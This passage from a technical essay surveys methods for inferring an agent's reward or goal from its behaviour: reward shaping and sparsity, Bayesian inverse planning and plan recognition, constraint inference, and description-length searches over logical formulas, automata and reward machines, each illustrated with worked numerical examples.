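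In the example with γ = 0.9, turning the goal payment into step costs requires a potential of 10 on every ordinary square. Learning from step costs is therefore equivalent to learning from the goal payment with every ordinary square initially valued at 10. That is more than any square is worth, since even the step into the goal pays only 9. The agent keeps exploring because it overvalues the squares it hasn't visited. *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* proves that either penalising actions or changing the initial values makes such exploration tractable. Wiewiora's result shows that these two methods are closely related.

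Sowerby and colleagues partly attribute fast learning to a large action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. They report gaps of 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the step cost and 0.0509 for a combination of the two. But shaping does not change the gap. The reported gaps differ because, with a discount factor of 0.95, the three rewards give the same incentives at scales of 1, 20 and 21. Multiplying every reward by 20 would not change the actions of a Q-learner that starts its estimates at zero and chooses actions only by comparing them. So the gap is unlikely to explain why the step cost works better on this chain.

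Dense rewards are not always quicker to learn from. On the same chain, Sowerby and colleagues gave the agent a constant reward at regularly spaced subgoals, and it learned more slowly than with a penalty for each step and a reward at the goal. Subgoal rewards that rose towards the goal worked better. They also found a reward that assigned a value to every state but did much worse than a carefully designed one.

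### Trading sparsity for easier learning

The most helpful potential for a learner is the optimal value of each state. Shaping with it gives the best action an expected reward of zero and every other action a penalty equal to what the agent loses by taking that action once and then acting optimally. The agent can then act optimally by maximizing only its next expected reward. In the robot's hall, this is the version with a penalty for waiting, so the reward that is easiest to learn from also has the smallest L1 norm. On a larger map, it penalizes nearly every mistake in every state, so it is usually dense.

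*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) bases a definition of sparsity on this idea. Roughly, a reward counts as "potentially sparse" if some potential would improve the performance of an agent that looks only one step ahead. By that standard, the reward at the charger is sparse, because waiting and entering the corridor both give no reward at first. The penalty for waiting is not sparse, although it also has only one non-zero entry.

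*Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, Radanovic et al., 2021) proposes a compromise between sparsity and ease of learning. Its method, ExpRD, starts from a task that gives reward only at a goal and assumes that a teacher already knows the optimal policies. The teacher may put rewards on B additional states and chooses them to make learning as easy as possible.

ExpRD measures how informative a reward is using hypothetical agents that look different numbers of steps ahead. For each state and each wrong action, it calculates how much worse the wrong action looks to each agent than the right one, and penalises any shortfall from the true long-run loss. The reward shaped by the optimal values has no shortfall at any horizon, so it gets the best possible score. For a fixed set of rewarded states, finding the most informative reward is a concave problem that standard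 solvers can handle. ExpRD builds the set greedily, adding whichever state improves the score most until it has added B states.

The experiments used a grid of 49 squares divided into four rooms, where 10% of actions were random and one action at the goal earned a reward of 10. Adding rewards by hand at five important squares, such as the entrances to rooms, with 1 for the right action and −1 for the others, led the agent to learn suboptimal behaviour. ExpRD fixed this by choosing better values for the same five squares. It also did well when it chose the squares itself, and three of its own worked about as well as the five hand-picked ones. The dense reward shaped by the optimal values made learning trivial.

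In a second task, the agent had to pick up a key near one end of a line and carry it to a goal at the other. It failed to learn from the original reward, but rewarding five additional states improved learning substantially. ExpRD's rewards included a large one for picking up the key.

ExpRD does not stay within the shaping class, so its guarantee is weaker. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the old one, but some of the old optimal policies may no longer be optimal. More importantly, the constraints use the transition probabilities of a particular map. If a wall moves, the new reward is not guaranteed to lead to the right behaviour, whereas potential shaping would preserve it. ExpRD therefore meets the first standard of success, the same behaviour in the same environment, but is not guaranteed to meet the second.

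The best compromise also changes as the agent learns. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the original measure ignores the agent's current policy, and proposes one that adapts to it. Devidze's thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), rates a reward for completing the task as interpretable but uninformative, and potential-based shaping as informative but hard to interpret.

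For an artificial agent, a designer can often avoid this trade-off by using two rewards from the same class, a sparse one for people to read and a dense one for training. The two can still produce different agents in practice, so a person who has approved the sparse reward also needs to check the trained agent. The trade-off is harder to avoid when the learner also has to understand the rewards, as a student does in Devidze and colleagues' example of educational games.

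## Assuming that the agent is heading for a goal: inverse planning and plan recognition

On the three-state chain and on the grid with a goal in the corner, a preference for sparsity often led to a reward for reaching a single place. A goal-state prior assumes this kind of reward from the start, giving zero probability to every reward except those for reaching one of a list of goals.

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) use such priors to model how people interpret each other's behaviour. Inverse planning infers an agent's goal from its actions, using a model of how the agent plans for a given goal. In their mazes, the agent receives a reward of −1 for each straight move or moment spent standing still, and −√2 for each diagonal move, until it reaches its goal. A 17-by-9 maze allows at most 153 single-goal reward functions of this kind, or only three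 if the experimenter marks three squares as the possible goals.

The observer applies Bayes' rule to the goals:

P(goal | actions, map) ∝ P(actions | goal, map) · P(goal | map)

The first factor on the right comes from a noisily rational planner:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of taking the action and then the best route to the goal)

The rationality parameter β is 0 for an agent that moves at random, and large for one that almost always takes the best action.

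### Two goals in a corridor

An agent stands at 0 in a corridor, with possible goals at +5 and −5. It can step left or right, each step costs 1, β is 1, and the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely. If the goal is +5, stepping right leads to a total cost of 5 and stepping left to a total cost of 7, so the agent steps right with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If the goal is −5, that probability is 0.12. One step to the right therefore raises the observer's probability for +5 from 0.5 to 0.88. A second step to the right multiplies the odds by e² again, which raises the probability to 0.98.

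How quickly the observer becomes confident about the goal depends on β. After one step, the observer gives the goal a probability of 0.73 if β is 0.5, and 0.98 if β is 2. An observer who sets β too high, and so overestimates how careful the agent is, will be too confident too early.

The inference also depends on the prior over the goals. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from situations described in words, gives a higher prior probability to goals that are easier to reach. Suppose the goals are at +8 and −5, and each extra step of distance divides a goal's prior probability by e. The odds then start at about 20 to 1 in favour of −5, and the agent has to take two steps to the right before +8 becomes the more probable goal. This is another kind of simplicity prior, since it favours the goal with the shortest plan.

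Now suppose the agent has no goal and only wants to be far from −5. It values each position by its distance from −5, so a step to the right is worth 2 more than a step to the left, and the agent steps right with probability 0.88. The observer considers only +5 and −5 as possible goals and is 98% sure of +5 after two steps, as before. Further steps make the observer more confident in this mistake. Checking how well the goal explains the steps would not expose the mistake, because a goal at +5 explains them just as well as the aversion does.

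If the observer adds the aversion to the list and gives each of the three motives a prior of one third, the posterior after two steps is 49.5% for +5, 49.5% for the aversion and about 1% for −5. The first two probabilities stay equal until the agent reaches +5. An agent with that goal stops there, while one avoiding −5 keeps walking if the corridor continues.

The error is the same as with the fleeing demonstrator on the three-state chain, but the cause is different. The linear programme in that case could represent the aversion but scored the goal higher, whereas here the aversion has a prior probability of zero, so no evidence can make it more probable.

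### How people infer goals in mazes

Baker and colleagues tested several goal-state priors against human judgement. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a small circle move through a maze with three marked goals: A in the upper right, B in the lower right corner, and C, whose position varied. A wall stood in the way, with a gap in some mazes. The instructions described the circles as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Each animation paused before the circle arrived, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

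In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point on it. In the third, 23 people watched up to four paths by the same alien and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models:

- The single-goal model assumes one fixed goal, so it can explain a detour only as noise.
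- The changing-goal model lets the agent switch to another goal after any step, with a set probability.
- The subgoal model lets the agent pass through one other square on the way to its final goal.
- The last-move model looks only at the latest step, which amounts to a changing-goal model with a new goal drawn at every step.

The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with the average human answers.

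| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, all four models gave similar answers for most paths, and only a few trials separated them. In these trials the wall had a gap, and an agent heading for B would have saved steps by going through it. When the agent went around the wall instead, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even though the agent's latest moves fitted both goals equally. The last-move model did not predict this preference. If the agent then turned towards B, people switched to B at once, while the single-goal model still rated A more likely because of the earlier detour.

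The single-goal and subgoal models did badly in the second experiment because they assign one final goal to the whole path, so the goal they infer cannot vary along it. In the third experiment, the single-goal model always predicted the most direct route. The changing-goal model interpreted each detour as a change of goal and predicted more changes, which made its predictions unstable.

The subgoal model's prior guards against the opposite error, since enough subgoals can explain any path perfectly. Suppose half of all agents have a subgoal, which is equally likely to be any of the 136 squares in the third experiment's maze. A particular subgoal then starts out 136 times less probable than no subgoal. With β at 1, a detour of two extra steps is roughly e², or 7.4, times as probable if the agent meant to visit that square. Two such detours multiply the odds by 55, which is too little to overcome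 the prior, but three multiply them by 403, which is enough. If each detour takes four extra steps, two detours are enough. The participants' predictions followed this pattern. They were more inclined to infer a subgoal when the detours were longer, and when paths from different starting points all went through the same square.

Baker and colleagues also calculated the probability of the paths under each model. In every experiment, the model that best matched people's judgements also gave the paths the highest probability. They suggest that people infer both the goal and the kind of goal from the behaviour. An automated observer could do the same by putting a prior over several goal-state priors, but it could only choose among the kinds of goal its designers had included.

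The high correlations show that people reason much as these models do, but not that either finds the right goal. The experimenters drew each path with a destination in mind, so when the agent went around the wall and then turned to B, its destination had been B from the start. The people who first favoured A were mistaken, and so were the models that agreed with them. The participants also had no reason to think about aversions, because the instructions told them the aliens were moving towards goals. Baker and colleagues mention their related work on whether one agent is chasing or fleeing another, so inverse planning can recognise avoidance when someone includes it among the hypotheses.

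### Comparing plans that fit the observations with plans that don't

These models need the cost of the best route to every goal from every state, which is impractical to calculate in a large problem. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, use ordinary planning software to calculate only the costs they need. Their first version filters the goals, keeping a goal if at least one lowest-cost plan for it contains the observed actions in the observed order. The plan can include other actions in between, which the observer may have missed.

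In one of their examples, six lettered blocks stand in a tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from top to bottom. The agent is going to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". The observer sees it take T off A, later take R off E, and later pick up T. The shortest plan for each word has 14 actions. A 14-action plan for "tray" can include the three observed actions, but any plan for "year" or "yeast" that includes them is longer, so only "tray" remains.

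Ramírez and Geffner tested the filter on lists of about 20 words. An average of 10 words remained after it processed a tenth of the agent's actions, and 1.2 after it processed them all. The correct word always remained because the test plans were optimal. If a real agent wastes even one step, the filter removes the true goal.

A year later, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the filter with probabilities. For each goal G, a planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observed actions and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference in cost determines how well the goal predicts the observations:

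Δ(G) = cost with the observed actions − cost without them

P(observations | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ(G)))

Suppose an agent can move up, down, left or right on a grid. One possible goal is straight above it, and two others are above it, one to the left and one to the right. The agent moves up. All three goals pass the filter, because each has a shortest plan that begins with that move. Without that first move, the agent would need two extra steps to reach the goal straight above and none to reach the others. With β at 1, the three likelihoods are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.5, and equal priors give a posterior of 47% for the goal straight above and 27% for each of the others.

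In the corridor, every plan for +5 includes the step from 0 to 1, so the likelihood of that step is 1 if the goal is +5. If the goal is −5, a plan that includes the step takes 7 steps instead of 5, and the likelihood is 0.12. The posterior for +5 is 0.89 after one step and 0.98 after two. These values are nearly the same as before, and the agent that only avoids −5 misleads this observer just as badly.

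Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six domains, including spelling words with blocks, delivering packages and attacking computer servers. They gave the method between a tenth and all of the actions in a hidden plan and checked whether the hidden goal was among those it rated most probable. With an optimal planner, it was among them in 75% to 100% of problems after a tenth of the actions, depending on the domain, and in every problem after half of the actions. This test is lenient when goals tie, and in the word problems an average of six words out of 20 tied as most probable after a tenth of the actions.

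Accuracy also depends on the planner. The optimal planner took 20 to 35 minutes for each word problem. A fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds took less than a minute, but even with every action observed, the hidden word was among the answers rated most probable in only 73% of problems. Such a planner may overestimate some plan costs more than others, which leads to errors about the goal. Ramírez and Geffner's *Goal Recognition over POMDPs* extends the approach to actions with random results and to agents that cannot observe their whole situation.

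### Plans that fail

A method that compares the costs of complete plans assumes that the agent can still reach its goal. Suppose an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. It uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem, without noticing that it can no longer open the next one. No successful plan for the blue gem includes this action, so the cost of reaching the gem in a way that matches the observations is infinite. The method therefore gives the true goal a probability of zero when the agent most needs help.

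Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, deal with this by changing the planner. Their agent stops searching for a plan after examining a limited number of states, and the limit varies at random. It then follows the partial plan to the most promising state found and plans again. A short search can easily miss the second door, so wasting the key becomes a plausible mistake for someone who wants the blue gem.

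Their algorithm, sequential inverse plan search (SIPS), keeps a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. When the agent moves, SIPS gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. It extends a hypothetical plan only when the plan has run out or the agent has departed from it, which saves computation. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it can discard the improbable ones and bring back goals close to the agent's current position.

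In a pilot study with eight people and ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, the correlation with human judgements was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a noisily rational planner. On one path, the agent picked up a key and then turned back for a second one, which it needed only for the blue gem. People and SIPS then rated the blue gem as the more likely goal. Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because a planner that slips at random is fairly likely to undo its last few steps.

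Zhi-Xuan and colleagues then measured how often each method ranked the true goal first. One version of Bayesian IRL sampled the states at random. The other had an unfair advantage because it was given the agent's whole path in advance and could concentrate its computation there. The table shows accuracy after a quarter and three quarters of each path.

| Domain (number of goals) | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, path known |
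|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Spelling words (5) | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Attacks on servers (20) | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

Early in the path, SIPS was more accurate than both alternatives in three of the four domains. Later in the path, the version of Bayesian IRL that was given the path was more accurate than SIPS in all four domains, and ordinary Bayesian IRL was also more accurate than SIPS in the taxi domain. In the gem and server domains, ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing because its calculations had not converged. Much of the advantage of SIPS therefore comes from needing less computation. It took an average of 0.86 seconds per step in the gem domain, compared with 154 seconds for ordinary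 Bayesian IRL.

The inefficient test paths came from the same planner model that SIPS assumes, so these figures are somewhat inflated. But SIPS also did well on paths produced by five people. After three quarters of each path, it ranked the right goal first 79% of the time with gems and 73% of the time with words, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing.

All these tests include the true goal in a fixed list of candidates, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people can have infinitely many goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) replaces the fixed list with goals generated from the observations. When the agent puts the block "i" on the block "n", for example, the method generates "pink" as a word the agent may be spelling. It then evaluates the candidates by inverse planning. This helps when the true goal is an unusual word, but an observer that considers only words will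 still misread an agent that is trying to keep two blocks apart.

### What a list of goals leaves out

Some motives can't be satisfied by reaching a final state. A person tending a fire wants it to keep burning, and a guard wants to remain near a door. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, costs stop permanently once the agent arrives, so an agent that wants to reach a place and one that wants to stay there look the same until something moves them away.

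An agent that wants to stay near 0 in the corridor, where it has to step left or right, will step right, then left, and so on. Each pair of steps cancels out, so the observer stays undecided between +5 and −5 however long this continues. Here, though, the observer can notice that something is wrong, because after ten pairs the behaviour is about 6,000 times less probable under either goal than under random movement. Under a model that allows the goal to change, the same steps would look like constant changes of mind.

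The agent will also pursue a goal on the list however far away it is. It loses 1 unit of reward for each step until it arrives, so it will walk a thousand squares if it has to. Someone who walks five minutes for a coffee would not walk five hours for one, and observing the short walk doesn't show us how far they would go. An agent trained on the inferred goal has no distance at which it gives up, and it can't weigh the goal against a second one.

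Bayes' rule doesn't impose these limits. Ramírez and Geffner's goals can combine several conditions, such as the destinations of six packages, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' framework accepts numerical rewards and could in principle use a grammar to compose goals. But as the list of candidate motives grows, more of them will fit any given path. In the corridor example, adding the aversion turned a confident answer into an even split.

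People also pursue goals within limits, such as crossing a park without stepping on the grass. An observer who considers only goals has to explain the detour around the grass as noise, a change of mind or a visit to a subgoal on the gravel path. An observer who assumes the subgoal may even predict future walks well, but only while the path stays where it is.

### Adding constraints to a known goal

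Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the observer already knows the reward and the map, and look for the constraints that best explain why the agent did not act as expected. A constraint forbids a state, an action or anything with a certain feature. They model paths as maximum-entropy IRL does, except that forbidden paths have probability zero and the normaliser, Z(C), sums only over the paths the constraints C permit. The reward is fixed, so the only way to make the demonstrations more probable is to reduce Z(C) by forbidding other paths. The best constraint removes the most probability from the alternatives without forbidding anything the demonstrator did.

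Suppose a walker wants to get across a park. The lawn takes 4 steps, the gravel path takes 6 and the road around the park takes 8, and each step has a reward of -1. The model predicts the lawn with probability 0.87, the path with 0.12 and the road with 0.02. The walker takes the path. If the lawn is forbidden, the predicted probability of the path rises to 0.88, 7.5 times as high as before.

Forbidding the road as well would raise the likelihood to 1. In the limit, likelihood alone favours forbidding everything that the demonstrator never did. Scobee and Sastry's derivation treats all sets of constraints as equally probable beforehand, so it doesn't prefer small sets. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their algorithm as starting with no constraints and repeatedly adding the one that increases the likelihood most. The preference for few constraints has to come from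 a penalty on the size of the set, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes in the objective it states.

The observer's conclusions depend on the size of the penalty. If each constraint carries a penalty of 1, in units of log-likelihood, the observer infers after the first walk that the lawn is forbidden, and after eight walks that the road is too. But a walker who was free to use the road, and took it on 12% of walks, would have a 0.36 probability of never taking it in eight walks.

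Adding a constraint works well when the goal is right and the constraint is strict. An agent that has learned "cross the park, but never on grass" will behave correctly in another park, whereas an agent with a subgoal on the gravel path will not. This depends on choosing the right constraint. If the shortcut crosses three squares of lawn, forbidding any one of them blocks it and explains the walk equally well. A penalty on the number of forbidden squares favours forbidding just one, although the walker more probably avoids grass in general. A penalty on the number of rules would treat "no grass" and a ban on one square equally.

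The method also treats unwillingness and inability alike. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a general model of a car allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car stays below 100 km/h because of a speed limit and below 4 m/s² because of its engine. Both count as constraints. If the owner fits a stronger engine, only the acceleration constraint should disappear, but we can't tell from the driving data which constraint comes from the engine.

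Exceptions are a bigger problem. Scobee and Sastry point out that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it. If the walker takes the gravel path 99 times and crosses the lawn once, a ban on the lawn gives that one walk a probability of zero. A numerical aversion allows for the exception, since an extra penalty of about 6.6 for crossing the lawn predicts one crossing for every 99 walks on the path. Similarly, "stay between −2 and +2" can serve as a constraint for an agent that maintains its position, but only if nothing ever pushes the agent outside that range.

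The repair does not help the observer in the corridor, where the agent only wants to be far from −5. If the observer assumes that the goal is +5, paths through −5 are already very improbable, so forbidding −5 makes the observed walk less than 0.1% more probable. That gain is too small to outweigh any reasonable penalty for adding the constraint. If the observer assumes no goal, forbidding −5 still doesn't explain why the agent keeps moving right. Only one of the 32 possible five-step walks reaches −5, so forbidding it raises the probability of five steps to the right from 1/32 to 1/31.

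Constraint inference therefore needs the correct goal before it starts. Scobee and Sastry sometimes assume a simple reward, such as minimising the time to a destination. For their test with people walking around an obstacle, they first used IRL to learn the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The ambiguity that a simplicity prior was supposed to resolve returns at that earlier step.

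## The shortest formula, automaton or program that fits

A language with words such as "then", "or" and "never" can express a goal together with a limit on how to reach it, such as crossing a park without stepping on the grass. It can also express many other motives that would explain the same walk across the park, so methods that search such a language usually favour short descriptions.

### Bits for the reward and bits for the behaviour

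Imagine an observer who has to send a colleague an exact record of what an agent did. The observer first sends a reward, and then sends the agent's actions in a code that gives short names to the actions this reward makes probable. The length of the message in bits is

L(R) + L(D | R), where L(D | R) = −log₂ P(D | R)

An action with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, one with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits, and one with probability 1 takes none. The minimum description length rule picks the reward with the shortest total message. The length of that message is the sum of a penalty and a misfit, both measured in bits.

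For the colleague to decode the message, the sum of 2^(−L(R)) over all rewards must not exceed 1. It follows that at most 2^k rewards can have a length L(R) of k bits or less, a point *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) makes for predictors in general. Conversely, any prior defines a language. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) gives each program a code length equal to minus the logarithm of its prior probability, to within one bit.

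Suppose a woman walks to her office by one of two equally short routes, one of which passes a bakery. The reward "reach the office" takes 6 bits to describe and gives each route probability 1/2, so each walk adds 1 bit. The reward "visit the bakery, then reach the office" takes 11 bits and gives the bakery route probability 15/16, so each walk past the bakery adds only 0.09 bits. After five such walks, the totals are 11 bits for the short reward and 11.5 for the long one. After six, they are 12 and 11.6, so the long reward is preferred.

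If she takes the other route once, encoding that walk takes 1 bit under the short reward and 4 bits under the long one. She then has to pass the bakery nine times, instead of six, before the long reward gives the shorter total description. If the bakery stood on the only short route, both rewards would predict her walks equally well, so the total description would stay 5 bits longer under the long reward, however much she liked the bakery.

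### Desires built from "and", "or" and "then"

*Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires* (Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues, 2017) uses a language of this kind to model how people explain each other's actions. Its expressions join places with And, Or and Then, as in "(coffee and milk, or tea) then a scone". The prior penalises longer expressions. The model lists expressions breadth first, finds every sequence of visits that satisfies each one, and assumes that the agent tends to choose the lowest-cost sequence.

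In one test, an agent visits place A and then place C. The desires "A then C" and "A and C" are equally long, and the walk satisfies both. But an agent that wants A and C in any order could just as well have started with C, so the walk is half as probable under "A and C" as under "A then C", a difference of 1 bit. If the agent repeats the walk on a second day, the difference grows to 2 bits. "(A or B) then C" also fits, but it is longer, and its rating under the model was the lowest of the three.

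Velez-Ginorio and colleagues showed 33 people 19 such scenes, 11 of them covering two days, and asked how strongly they believed that the walker had each of three desires. The model's answers correlated with theirs at 0.92. A second model, which kept the preference for short expressions but checked only whether the walk satisfied the desire, correlated at 0.80. That model can't distinguish "A then C" from "A and C", whereas people favoured the ordered desire and became more confident in it after the second day.

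The difference between the two correlations had a 95% interval from 0.009 to 0.18, which barely excludes zero. Participants also rated only the three desires that the full model had ranked highest for each scene. The experiment therefore shows that people weigh these explanations much as the model does, but not that they would have thought of the same ones.

### Formulas that random behaviour rarely satisfies

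*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) infers a specification, a rule that sorts whole paths into successes and failures. Used as a reward, it gives 1 for a successful path and 0 for any other. The specification is a formula in a temporal logic whose operators mean "at every step so far", "at least once so far" and "ever since". In the paper's example, a robot on a grid already has rules to reach a yellow charging tile and avoid red lava. A human operator gives five demonstrations to teach it one more rule, that after stepping in blue water it must visit a brown drying tile before it recharges.

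A small grammar generates 930 candidate formulas from the four colours. The prior treats them all alike, so it does not penalise length. A formula scores higher the more often the demonstrations satisfy it compared with random actions. If all five demonstrations satisfy both formulas A and B, but random actions satisfy A half as often as B, then A is 2⁵ = 32 times as probable.

This score favours the strictest formula that the demonstrations satisfy. In a rich enough language, that would be a formula that accepts only the five observed paths. The grammar can't express such a formula, so limiting the candidates prevents this overfitting, as a length penalty does elsewhere.

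The preference for strict formulas also makes the search faster. The algorithm orders the formulas by implication and works from the strictest to the most permissive. It calculates the success rate of random actions only when a formula accepts more demonstrations than all the formulas directly before it. The search took 172 calculations and about 95 seconds, and found exactly the rule about drying off.

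Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues contrast this with a numerical reward that maximum-entropy IRL learned for recharging without touching lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, the best path under that reward was safe on the original grid, but it went through the lava when they removed one charging tile. A rule that forbids lava outright does not depend on where the chargers are. The learned rule can also tolerate an occasional failed demonstration, which Scobee and Sastry's constraints cannot. This is only one example, though, and the correct rule was on the list.

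The model also cannot learn from detours, because it treats all successful paths as equally likely except for differences in probability that come from the environment. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) replaces it with a model of an agent that plans, and gives a way to do the calculation in time that grows polynomially rather than exponentially with episode length.

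### Small automata and surprising detours

An explicit length term appears in the successor method, which Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, call DISS. Its language is the set of finite automata over the tile colours. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states, moves between them as the agent crosses coloured tiles, and accepts a path that ends in one of certain states. The length of an automaton is the number of bits needed to list its states, its accepting states and its transitions, and the transitions take up most of that. DISS minimises

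size of the automaton + θ × surprise

where the surprise is −ln P(demonstrations | automaton). This is a two-part description length, although the units differ slightly. The surprise uses natural logarithms, so a strict count in bits would set θ to 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. In their experiments θ was 1, which leans a little further towards small automata.

There are infinitely many automata, so DISS uses the surprise to direct its search. Suppose its current guess is "recharge and avoid lava", and a demonstrator who has slipped into the water detours to a drying tile instead of taking a shorter path straight to the charger. The detour is improbable under that guess, so DISS labels the direct path a failure. A logic solver then lists the 20 smallest automata that agree with all the labels so far, DISS draws one of them with a preference for smaller ones, and the cycle repeats. DISS sometimes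 accepts a worse guess, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best so far.

Both tests used an 8-by-8 grid where wind pushes the agent down with probability 1/32. In one, DISS was given the rules about charging and lava and a single unfinished path, and it found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it was given two complete paths and no rules. Both times it learned that the agent has to dry off between the water and the charger. A rival method that tried automata in order of size examined many more and did worse, so preferring short descriptions helped little without a way to find the right one.

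The learned automata still differed from the true one in what they accepted after certain tiles. On this grid, with a planning horizon of 15 steps, the learned and true automata led to almost the same behaviour. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues add that if the demonstrator's grid contains no lava, nobody can learn from the demonstrations that lava is forbidden. In that case the size term favours an automaton without a rule about lava, because it is smaller and fits the paths equally well. An agent trained on that automaton would have no reason to avoid lava on another grid.

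### The machine with the fewest nodes

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) look for the smallest reward machine, an automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives a reward that depends on its current node and the label of the place the agent reaches. Its size is its number of nodes, regardless of how many different reward values it gives.

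The observer knows the labels and how probable each action is after every sequence of labels up to some length, but doesn't see the rewards or the nodes. If the agent acts differently in the same square after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different nodes. A logic solver checks whether a machine with one node can satisfy all such requirements, then a machine with two, and so on. Ordinary IRL then finds the rewards. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) similarly tries machines of increasing size, but in the easier case where the learner can see the rewards.

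In the first test, an agent patrolled four rooms on a 4-by-4 grid in a fixed order. From sequences of up to six labels, the solver found six machines, each the true four-node machine with its nodes renamed. Shehab and colleagues assumed that it doesn't matter how long the agent stays in a room, which left 7,264 pairs of sequences to tell apart. Without that assumption, there were 168,341 pairs and the solver took 7 seconds instead of 0.8, but it still found the true machine.

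They also prove that if the map has S states and the true machine has at most u nodes, sequences of up to S × u² labels are enough for the learned machine to produce the same behaviour as the true one on that map, after sequences of any length. If both machines run side by side as the agent moves, the machines and the agent's position can be in at most S × u² joint configurations, so a longer sequence must repeat one. Cutting out the loops leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same configuration. So if the machines ever lead to different behaviour, they do so after some sequence within the limit. For the patrol the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 labels, although six were enough in practice.

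The theorem assumes a noisily rational agent, correct labels, a correct upper bound on the number of nodes, and exact action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues leave learning from a finite number of demonstrations to future work. The proof covers every machine within the bound that meets the requirements, not only the smallest, so the guarantee comes from the bound and the long sequences. Choosing the fewest nodes only determines which of the equivalent machines the observer reports.

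A simpler argument gives a guarantee for short descriptions in general. Suppose a demonstrator never makes mistakes, the observer sees its action in m situations drawn independently from some source, and a reward of at most k bits predicts all those actions. At most 2^k rewards are that short. One that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of situations has a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m of fitting all m. With probability at least 1 − δ, no such reward survives if

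m ≥ (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For k = 18 and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 310 situations. The shortest reward that fits will then predict at least 95% of further actions from the same source. But any list of 2^18 rewards fixed in advance would give the same guarantee, however long the rewards on it were. The guarantee also doesn't cover situations from another source, such as a building with different walls.

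Another test by Shehab and colleagues shows that the smallest machine that fits can have fewer nodes than the true one. A robot had to stack three blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. Success gave a reward of 1 on every later step. Passing through d gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. More than 1,000 machines fitted when Shehab and colleagues allowed four nodes, but only one did, up to renaming, when they allowed three.

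A smaller machine fits because the robot can no longer affect its reward once it has succeeded or failed, so it acts at random in both cases. The three-node machine can treat success and failure as the same node and still make the robot avoid d, by giving a single reward on arrival at b that is worth as much as all the later rewards. The robot's behaviour on the original table stays the same. But if someone adds a button that ends the episode, a robot that has succeeded has much more to lose by pressing it than one that has failed under the true reward, while the smaller machine gives both the same reason to press it or leave it alone.

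### The same task in two vocabularies

Suppose a robot's task is "fetch A, then B, never touching C". The direct way from A to B leads over C, and the only way round leads through squares D and E. An observer sees the robot go from A through D and E to B. The robot may be avoiding C, or its goal may be to pass through D and E. Both rewards predict the same path, so encoding the behaviour takes the same number of bits under either, and the choice between them depends on which reward has the shorter description.

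Suppose two vocabularies have eight words each, so each word takes 3 bits (ignoring the mark that ends an expression). The first has A, B, C, D, E, "then", "and" and "never". The second has A, B, C, "aisle", "then", "and", "always" and "not", where "aisle" means D followed by E.

| Motive | First vocabulary | Second vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid C | A then B and never C: 18 bits | A then B and always not C: 21 bits |
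| Pass through D and E | A then D then E then B: 21 bits | A then aisle then B: 15 bits |

The first vocabulary makes avoiding C 8 times as probable as taking the detour for its own sake, and the second makes the detour 64 times as probable as avoiding C. More demonstrations on this map would not change either ratio. If someone moves C into the aisle, a robot with the first vocabulary's reward takes the direct route, which is now clear, while a robot with the second vocabulary's reward still takes the detour and walks over C.

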